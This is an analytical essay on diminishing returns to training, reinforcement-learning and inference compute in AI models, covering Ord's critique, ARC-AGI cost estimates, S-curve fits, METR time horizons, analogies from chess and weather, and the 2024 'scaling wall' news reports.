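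ARC Prize revised its cost estimate for the large run twice after publication. The first estimate was about $3,400 a puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which raised the estimate to around $30,000. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* that o1-pro was a closer match in the compute used to answer, though still a proxy. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. On a chart with dollars on its axis, these revisions would have moved the point almost a full tenfold step to the right and then most of the way back, although the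 run used the same 5.7 billion tokens throughout.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. Easier puzzles tended to come back sooner, so plotting 82 alongside 41 and 53 would give the misleading impression that returns to reasoning were speeding up. If the 63 unanswered puzzles count as failures, the high-setting score falls to 30 per cent. ARC Prize left the high-setting result off its leaderboard.

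### What improvement looks like on a log-compute chart

Ord suggests comparing whole curves instead of single points. A better model can shift the curve to the left, make it steeper or raise the height at which it levels off.

When a line on these charts shifts left, every score takes less compute by the same factor. Ord estimates that the final o1 was about three times cheaper than its pre-release version at a given ARC-AGI score. On a line that gains 30 points per tenfold step, a threefold saving raises the score by about 14 points at any fixed budget.

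With a steeper slope, the compute required grows more slowly as accuracy rises. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. It halves the exponent in the compute needed for searching and so doubles the slope. If the slope of the o1 line doubled, going from 20 to 80 per cent accuracy would take 10 times as much compute instead of 100 times.

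A higher ceiling helps most when a system is already on the flat part of its curve, where no practical amount of extra compute would otherwise help. The released o3 may be an example. It scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI, whereas ARC Prize had found that systems using a single chain of reasoning clustered around 30 per cent.

These comparisons require curves that overlap on the compute axis. The models' scores must also be similar, because on an S-curve a model at 50 per cent accuracy will seem to scale better than one at 85 per cent.

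Ord ranks the shift to the left lowest, since a constant saving does little against exponential costs. That is fair for a single saving, but developers keep making new ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On the o1 line, that would add 21 to 30 points a year at a constant budget, until the score neared its ceiling. In April 2025, o4-mini took 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 took only 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold.

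In his forecast about o3, Ord assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year (threefold from better algorithms and 1.4-fold from cheaper hardware), so the thousandfold gap would take about five years to close. At Epoch AI's rates, it would take three to four years.

### How poor are the returns to RL compute?

Ord bases his estimate for RL on the two slopes in the o1 chart. The RL line is half as steep as the line for answering compute, so matching the gain from a tenfold increase in answering compute takes a hundredfold increase in RL compute. He checked this against a chart from the o3 launch, where AIME accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each. He also found that o1, with roughly a tenth of o3's RL training, needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which is close to what the rule predicts.

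Those returns were still a bargain, because RL began as a tiny part of the training bill:

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11.0 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row is one tenfold step along a logarithmic RL axis, and on a straight line each step would bring the same gain. The first step adds 9 per cent to the total, while the last multiplies it by nine. In July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord concluded that the other leading companies had perhaps one more cheap tenfold step left. He also guessed that a gain as large as that between successive early GPT models would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which nobody could afford.

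Epoch AI replied that the evidence is limited. The slopes come from a few points on axes without numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In an experiment Epoch AI cites, one recipe had more than twice the slope of another, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3 did.

Progress over time didn't slow when reasoning models arrived, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, progress was roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models. The trend on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, did not change. This is weak evidence against Ord's estimate, because the speed-up coincided with more RL and more answering compute, and he expected gains as long as both were cheap to increase.

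### S-curves with a ceiling

The experiment Epoch AI mentions comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula closely predicted scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Although it covered only a doubling of compute, this was a real forecast of a large run.

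Going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain on this curve takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. B was about 2 for the team's best recipe in one comparison, so the factor is about four. Ord's figure for going from 20 to 80 per cent on AIME was 10,000. The two figures measure different things, because Khatri and colleagues tested on problems like those in training, left out the start of each run when fitting the curve, and measured gains relative to the ceiling. Their curve also levels off much sooner. After four-fifths of the gain, another tenfold increase in compute delivers nearly all of the rest, and compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

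This is a true plateau, but it applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. In one setup, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs varied by only about 0.02. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, so a developer who judged them by short runs would have rejected both. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

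The early part of a curve may not show whether it will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Both fits were excellent and often nearly identical. They then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. They also proved, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. The straight line of dots in the o1 chart is therefore compatible with a ceiling just beyond the chart's right-hand edge.

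Developers nevertheless treat the straight line as a goal. Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL system "optimized for sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth on its training problems. Meta's axis counts training steps, which take more compute as a model's answers get longer. Its line may therefore not stay straight if plotted against the logarithm of compute.

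In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, especially in maths, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, a loss that first-attempt accuracy alone doesn't show. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised one model's first-attempt accuracy from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share of problems it solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent. So RL sometimes only helps a model find solutions in fewer attempts, and sometimes also lets it solve problems that repeated sampling of the original model would miss.

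### Have rising answering costs paid for recent progress?

Much of this dispute uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's chart of horizon against cost to calculate hourly rates, dividing the cost of reaching a horizon by its length. At their most economical points, models ranged from 40 cents an hour to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the plateau they cost far more, with o3 at $350. He saw moderate evidence that hourly costs rise with the time horizon, which would mean that the horizon trend is partly due to unsustainable spending. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that its OpenAI prices were estimates, perhaps several times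 too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why AI models are costing more to run. A model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to have a person do, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second could make AI too expensive to use. According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably of the first kind, but its charts use invented data.

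*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …* (2026), a post on Redwood Research's blog, found that on tasks near each model's own time horizon, successful attempts by current frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would, with no upward trend across models. Capping spending barely slowed progress. The time horizon models could reach within the budget doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a thirty-second of the human cost or not capped at all.

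The post also explains why Ord's rates came out so high. A model's overall horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget needed to reach that horizon must also cover those tasks. For GPT-5, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while his method needs a budget of more than $10.

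This is the better evidence on METR's tasks because it covers more models and uses the cost of individual attempts, though the costs are estimates from token counts and list prices. Counting only successes could understate the models' costs, but including failures raised the costs of a few reasoning models without producing an upward trend. The result may not hold on other tasks. The large o3 run on ARC-AGI cost about 900 times as much as a person, and Redwood Research thinks that some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from using much more compute relative to human cost.

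### Where extra tokens stop helping

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) collected public results on four benchmarks and averaged the ten best scores within each range of token use. For models released in every half-year, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens. The curves were higher in each successive half-year and generally peaked at more tokens, but their slopes showed no consistent trend. In Ord's terms, models were getting better at any given token budget and could use larger budgets, but they were not gaining more from each tenfold increase in tokens.

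More training compute also reduced the tokens needed. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold reduction, though Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold. He also found that the cost of running one collection of benchmarks at a fixed score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimates varied widely, but at that rate Ord's thousandfold gap would close in under 20 months.

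The apparent levelling off is uncertain because different models make up different parts of each curve. If the models that produce the most tokens aren't the best ones, average accuracy will fall at the right-hand end of the curve even though each model would gain from more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem by giving the same models larger token budgets on a set of cybersecurity tasks. On a logarithmic token axis, newer models kept gaining at the highest budgets, while older ones gained less.

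AISI later extended the tests to software, maths and other fields and concluded that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates rose by up to 25 per cent with more compute, and tasks that would take a human expert longer needed more tokens. A fixed token budget therefore limits the length of the tasks a model can complete. Once a model can do everything that fits within the budget, its score stops rising, even if it could complete longer tasks with more tokens.

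## How poor the returns to compute are, and for what

Ord's criticism of reasoning models extends his earlier argument about pretraining. *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought released in January 2025, is still the strongest argument that compute yields very little improvement. Even there, Ord allows that returns could be good when measured in money even if they are poor when measured in loss.

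### What it takes to halve the loss

With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times, which matches Kaplan's chart. Ord's figures for data and model size imply that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the text or 8,000 times the parameters, provided nothing else limits the model. He argues that people would normally take the need for such increases, or for the roughly 70-fold jumps in compute between GPT models, as proof that an approach was failing.

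The calculation is right for the total loss, but the total includes the floor. If the floor in Kaplan's data were 1.69, as in the Chinchilla formula, the fall from 6 to 3 would cut the excess loss from 4.31 to 1.31, or by 70 per cent. (The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokenizers.) A second halving of the total, from 3 to 1.5, would be impossible with any amount of compute because 1.5 is below that floor. So "a million times per halving" describes one part of one chart and isn't a general rule.

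Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the exponent of 0.178 from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. That is a lot of compute, but the exponent doesn't measure how useful a halving is. The improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were both very noticeable, and each corresponds to only about one halving.

Ord doesn't think the companies were foolish to scale up. When they learned of the scaling laws, training runs were still so cheap that a large company could afford a run thousands of times bigger. The possible benefits, which at the high end include replacing more than half of all human labour, could justify the cost.

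### Steady progress from growing compute

Diminishing returns to compute needn't mean slowing progress over time, because compute itself has grown exponentially. Suppose a score rises by b points with every tenfold step, and compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year. After t years,

score = a + b × log(C₀ × g^t) = (a + b × log C₀) + (b × log g) × t

where a is a constant and the logarithms are base ten. The score rises by b × log g points a year, every year, and slows only when g falls. The excess loss follows a power law instead, so it falls by the same percentage each year.

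The table shows how much this depends on spending. It uses Ord's yearly growth rates, which are fourfold for training compute, threefold for better algorithms and 1.4-fold for cheaper chips.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold step | Excess loss removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 12 times | 11 months | 32% |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.2 times | 19 months | 20% |
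| Chips alone | 1.4 times | 6.8 years | 5% |

If budgets stopped growing, progress would continue at a little over half its current pace. The threefold figure for algorithms is the least certain part of this estimate, because researchers with less new compute for experiments might find fewer improvements.

One input, computing power, already shows signs of slower growth. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023. If training compute grew at that rate and algorithms kept improving as before, a tenfold step would take 14 months instead of 11. A single developer can increase its compute faster than the market only temporarily, by buying a larger share of the chips.

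Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, asks what would happen if the physical resources spent each year never grew at all. Lu reads the C in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work the model's arithmetic implies, and separates it from the energy it takes to do that work. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the share of the excess loss that remains after t years is

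(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the scaling exponent. Lu's chart uses an exponent of 0.063, closer to Kaplan's figure for the total loss than to Chinchilla's for the excess. Since the formula describes the excess, 0.154 seems the better choice. With that exponent and a doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, half the excess loss remains after ten years. Without any gain in efficiency, compute accumulates only in a straight line and the same halving takes 89 years. At the industry's recent twelvefold growth, it takes about 22 months.

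Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings. The formula still has the loss falling without them, but 89 years is too long for any company to wait. The rate of doubling is much less clear. Lu cites one estimate of 0.75 doublings a year, for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, and another equivalent to 4.1 a year, for the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance. Lu warns that the two estimates measure different things.

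### Chess, Go and the weather

Other fields turned exponentially growing computing power into steady gains before AI did. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects decades of records from five of them.

| Field | Gain per tenfold step | Growth in computing per year | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
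| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | 43 points in drilling success | 70% | 85% |

Elo rates players by their results against one another. The computing power used by chess programs grew tenfold about every seven years, so a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase implies 34 points a year. The programs actually gained 37.6 points a year. For weather, the computing trend implies that forecast error shrank by about 0.06°F a year, which matches the actual fall from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

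In chess, the logarithm arises because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies its work. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, the program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Weather models have a similar problem, because doubling their resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing.

The shares in the last column probably overstate computing's contribution, because algorithms also improved as computing and performance rose. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing caused the gains, since engineers in these fields routinely test whether longer runs give better results. But they also cite work showing that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 machine, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with vastly more hardware. That is hard to reconcile with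 attributing only 12 per cent to everything except computing. The protein result rests on five programs, and the oil result rests on BP, the only one of four companies whose data the team found usable.

They also present the gains as logarithmic, whereas economists usually assume power laws, but their own fits don't really settle which is right. A power law explains 80 per cent of the variation in chess and 63 per cent in Go, somewhat worse than the logarithm in one game and better in the other. The fitted exponents, between 0.02 and 0.11, are so small that the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart.

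These histories show that a field can keep improving for half a century despite very poor returns per unit of computing. Falling chip prices made much of that progress affordable, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow as chips improve more slowly. Even so, the hardware cost of the leading chess systems peaked around Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while the programs kept getting stronger.

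This is consistent with Ord's view. He agrees that AI progress over time is impressive, but he counts the growth of data centres as a cost, because someone has to pay for the exponentially growing inputs that have kept progress steady.

### Small gains over long tasks

A different objection to Ord concerns what the loss leaves out. When a task has many steps, a small improvement on each step can make a large difference to the whole. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the task at its first mistake. It completes t steps with probability p^t, so the longest task it completes with probability s has

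H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the model completes 69 steps half the time. At 99.5 per cent, it completes 138. Half a percentage point looks like nothing on a test of single steps, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the length.

For the length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the accuracy per step must rise from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 per cent. Someone who charted only the accuracy would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 percentage points and conclude that progress was running out.

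This is a good argument against inferring a plateau from a short test, but a weaker one about compute. Suppose the loss on each step follows the example curve of excess loss, so that p is e^(−loss). Then the length H is 0.69 divided by the loss, so it grows as C^0.154, which is the loss curve's exponent with the sign reversed. Doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute, the same factor as halving the excess loss, and each extra FLOP still adds less length than the one before.

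If task length H follows a power law in compute, it grows exponentially over time when compute does. With compute growing twelvefold a year, H would double about every 22 months. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon on software tasks doubled every seven months. If the simple model is roughly right, errors on those tasks fell much faster than the average loss would suggest, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates to explain the difference.

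To test how length alone affects models' performance, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added those numbers to a running total.

The team tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer at once. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink. The team sensibly declined to fit a scaling law, since each family had at most four sizes.

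Fifteen turns is far fewer than near-perfect accuracy on the first turn would predict if errors were independent and equally likely on every turn, so that assumption must be wrong here. To find out why, the team altered the record of a model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, as if it were continuing the pattern of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

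Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that could think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained. The team then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Even very large models couldn't get past six without written reasoning. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies per step of 99.81, 99.95 and 99.99 per cent, and it would be hard to tell the models apart by testing them on single additions.

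The independence assumption may fit real work better. In a study summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human can explain why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. But the formula assumes that agents never recover from mistakes. In practice they can notice and undo them, which would lengthen the tasks they complete. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are far more possible actions and may be several good plans. The exact lengths are therefore of little use outside the experiment. The warning about single-step tests still holds, because it depends only on mistakes adding up.

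### What the gains are worth

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". But he also writes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

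Value can grow exponentially with intelligence and still fall behind the cost of compute. Suppose value multiplies by v with each tenfold increase in compute, which is one unit of intelligence on Altman's scale. Value then grows as compute to the power log₁₀ v. If v is 3, the power is 0.48, and costs grow faster than value. Value keeps up with compute only if v is at least 10. Super-exponential growth would eventually pass that threshold, but *Three Observations* gives no measurements of value and no estimate of when this would happen.

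Falling costs help a company because a tenfold increase in effective compute then takes less than ten times the money, but they also help its competitors. If any given level of AI becomes ten times cheaper every year, a company has little time to earn back what it spent to reach that level first.

Investment can also make sense for some time without any such growth in value. Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million. If more computing raises the chance of striking oil by 43 percentage points, it saves about $280 million per well drilled. Suppose the first tenfold increase in computing costs $3 million, the second $30 million and the third $300 million, and each brings the same gain. (The real gains would run out sooner, since success can't exceed 100 per cent.) For a company drilling a single well, the first two steps are excellent investments and the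 third loses money. The early steps can therefore be worthwhile even with logarithmic returns, which limit how many steps are worth taking. A company with a hundred wells could profitably take two more steps than a company with one.

Developers train a model once and sell its answers to millions of customers, so a small gain per answer can cover an enormous training bill. Compute used for answering must be paid for every time, so its cost can't be spread across customers in the same way.

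It is harder to find out how much more a better model is worth. A participant in the forum discussion with Ord summarised OpenAI's position as saying that costs rise exponentially but so does value, and contrasted this with a simple reading of METR's time horizons. On that reading, if human labour has a fixed hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which can't justify more than double the compute. The participant found that implausible, and the estimate is probably too low for many jobs, because an assistant that can finish a whole project without supervision also saves the cost of the supervisor. But it could be too high if the longer tasks that models manage are unusually tidy. The participant asked for evidence on how value changes with capability, which the debate lacks.

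Revenue is the closest thing to a measurement of the returns to compute in money. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, a podcast on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, Lorica (2026) highlights explosive revenue growth and improving economics, but also mounting compute commitments, a dependence on coding and competition from models with downloadable weights. The revenue growth clearly counts against the idea that poor returns in loss mean poor returns in money. But it doesn't isolate the value of a better model, because revenue also grows when more customers discover an old one.

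Ord writes in his essay that if financial returns grew faster than spending, there would be room for only a few companies, each investing as much as it could. The AI frontier does look like that, but companies would behave the same way if they only expected such returns.

The largest potential gain is from AI that improves AI, and the most ambitious claims about value depend on it. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because returns diminish sharply, ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

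In a simplified version of such a loop, each gain produces a further gain r times as large. The total is 1 / (1 − r) times the original gain if r is below 1, and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, so self-improvement adds only 11 to 25 per cent to progress from other sources. That would be useful, but it could hardly make scaling economical by itself.

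A post from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, reached a similar result by analogy with chess. If machines design their successors at a speed proportional to the logarithm of their own intelligence, intelligence after time T grows like T × log T. As T goes from 100 to 1,000, intelligence would rise 15-fold, compared with 10-fold under linear growth. The author finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess in this way but says nobody can know for sure.

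Naam admits that his estimate is also uncertain, asks for better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He supports the estimate partly by claiming that there are no signs of acceleration, but Epoch AI found faster progress among reasoning models. That progress could come from more spending instead of a strong loop. Economists have only begun to model the loop's strength. METR (2026) describes a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists that works through several simple versions of the loop. In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

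His argument implies a limit on one route to very high returns, but not on the ordinary value of a model that writes software or reads contracts. Noah Smith, who published the essay, thinks AI will soon be superhuman in most respects, with or without an intelligence explosion.

### Diminishing in what?

People who disagree about returns are often using different units. For example, every row below comes from the same power law, the example curve. The last row uses the formula for long tasks.

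| Unit | Gain from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Gain from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Score on one-token answers | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Score on ten-token answers | 9 points | 12 points |
| Steps completed half the time | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Returns per tenfold increase in compute diminish in the first two units and grow in the other two. Returns per added FLOP diminish in all four, because the second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first.

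Chess has the same ambiguity, because the same results look poor when measured in Elo and better when measured as odds of winning. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which is logarithmic growth. By the definition of the scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds against any given opponent by four. The odds therefore grow as compute to the power 0.6, and doubling them takes only about three times the compute.

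The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for many benchmarks, can't settle how poor the returns to compute are. Epoch AI fits an S-curve to the scores on each benchmark and places models and benchmarks on one line. Equal distances on that line represent equal improvements only if the assumed S-curve has the right shape, and the zero and the size of a point are conventions. If a model family's ECI rises by a fixed number of points whenever its time horizon doubles, steady progress on a chart of ECI will appear as exponential growth on a chart of time horizon. Neither chart is a distorted version of the other, and no formula converts either measure into dollars.

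A claim that returns are diminishing needs to specify both what improved (loss, points, task length or revenue) and what the improvement is measured against (a FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute, a dollar or a year). Ord's millionfold figure is about total loss per FLOP, and Altman's optimism is about value per unit of intelligence, so both could be right.

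## Reports of a scaling wall and the charts behind them, 2024 to 2026

News stories about an AI "scaling wall" have often merged two claims. One is that a model's loss was higher than the established scaling law predicted for its compute. The other is that the loss fell about as much as predicted but the model still disappointed the people who tried it, which depends on what they had hoped for. The first would be evidence that scaling had stopped working, but showing it requires a loss figure and an extrapolation to compare it with.

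The power law makes disappointment with new models likely. On the example curve, the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowers the excess loss from 0.29 to 0.15, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.11. A successor with ten times GPT-4's compute would therefore improve the loss by only about a third as much as GPT-4 did, even if scaling worked as before.

### Image models and a curve that "peaked"

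One of the charts that people cited in 2024 covered image models rather than language models, and it did not plot compute. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how an image model's performance on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in its training data. They listed 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, and counted the matching images in five collections of captioned pictures. They then tested 34 models: 10 CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and 24 models that generate pictures from descriptions.

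The charts have a linear vertical axis for the score and a logarithmic horizontal axis for the number of training images that contain the concept. The lines are roughly straight, so each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency goes with a similar gain in points. The pattern remained after the team removed the 50 million training images that most resembled the test images, and it appeared in models trained only on synthetic pictures and captions.

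The Computerphile video *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, in which the computer scientist Mike Pound discusses the paper, presented the result as a curve that flattens. The curve correctly shows the same relation on a linear axis, but it bends because of the axis. The paper's data contain no plateau, only a slight dip among the most common concepts in some charts. A user called barsoap started a forum thread by sharing the video, and a viewer commenting there went well beyond diminishing returns, concluding that the current generation of generative models had peaked and would be a dead end.

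The charts also can't show how a larger model would do, because each line compares common and rare concepts within the same model. On the paper's new test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard image set, but the gap seemed to narrow among larger models.

A concept with 100 training images needs only 900 more for a tenfold increase, while one with 100,000 needs another 900,000. If the line also describes what happens when a developer adds images, collecting images of rare things would be far more efficient than enlarging the whole collection. Udandarao and colleagues are right that the models learn inefficiently from their data, but that is a finding about diminishing returns rather than a plateau.

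### Marcus's chart of exam scores

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued since 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In April 2024 he plotted MMLU scores for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were very large, but the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, over 13 months, was small.

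He recognised that a score can't go above 100 per cent and that the practical ceiling may be lower, but his gut feeling was that the models hadn't reached it yet. To avoid this limit, he added scores on Connections, a word-grouping puzzle in *The New York Times*, where models were still far behind bright humans. He again found a large improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and only a modest one from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

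The puzzle scores are the better evidence, and Marcus presented both charts as tentative. But the horizontal axis in each shows successive models, not training compute, and OpenAI hadn't published the training compute of GPT-4 Turbo. If it was close to GPT-4's, the scaling law implied only a small gain. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, which would make the small gain much stronger evidence of a plateau, but he gave no evidence for that suspicion. The charts show only that one company's scores rose slowly for a year.

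### The Orion leaks of November 2024

The phrase "scaling wall" became common after The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models appeared to be improving more slowly. The report was about Orion, OpenAI's next large model at the time, and relied on sources inside the company.

Later articles soon made the claim stronger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, which opens by saying that development "seems to have hit a ceiling", the step from GPT-4 to Orion was notably smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The headline of *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that scaling laws "break down". The laws predict a smaller improvement from each tenfold increase in compute than from the one before, so a smaller step can't show that they have broken down.

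Two people familiar with Orion told Bloomberg, in an article that TechCentral republished, that the model had missed OpenAI's desired performance and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

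These sources described a real shortfall at three companies at once, and the reporters were right to publish it. The remark about Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to evidence that a model fell short of a scaling law's prediction, because the source compared the result with what they expected from a model of that size. But the remark was about evaluations, and evaluation scores can lag even when the loss is falling normally. Nobody explained how OpenAI had set its target for Orion, which may have come from a scaling law or from what the company thought a product called GPT-5 would need.

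The suggested causes make it more plausible that the models fell short of the power law's predictions. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed a lack of code to train on. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, OpenAI had also trained Orion on synthetic text, which made it too similar to earlier models. A shortage of fresh data can bend a loss curve away from its power law, and the leaks may have described the start of such a bend. Confirming this would require the models' losses, which were not leaked.

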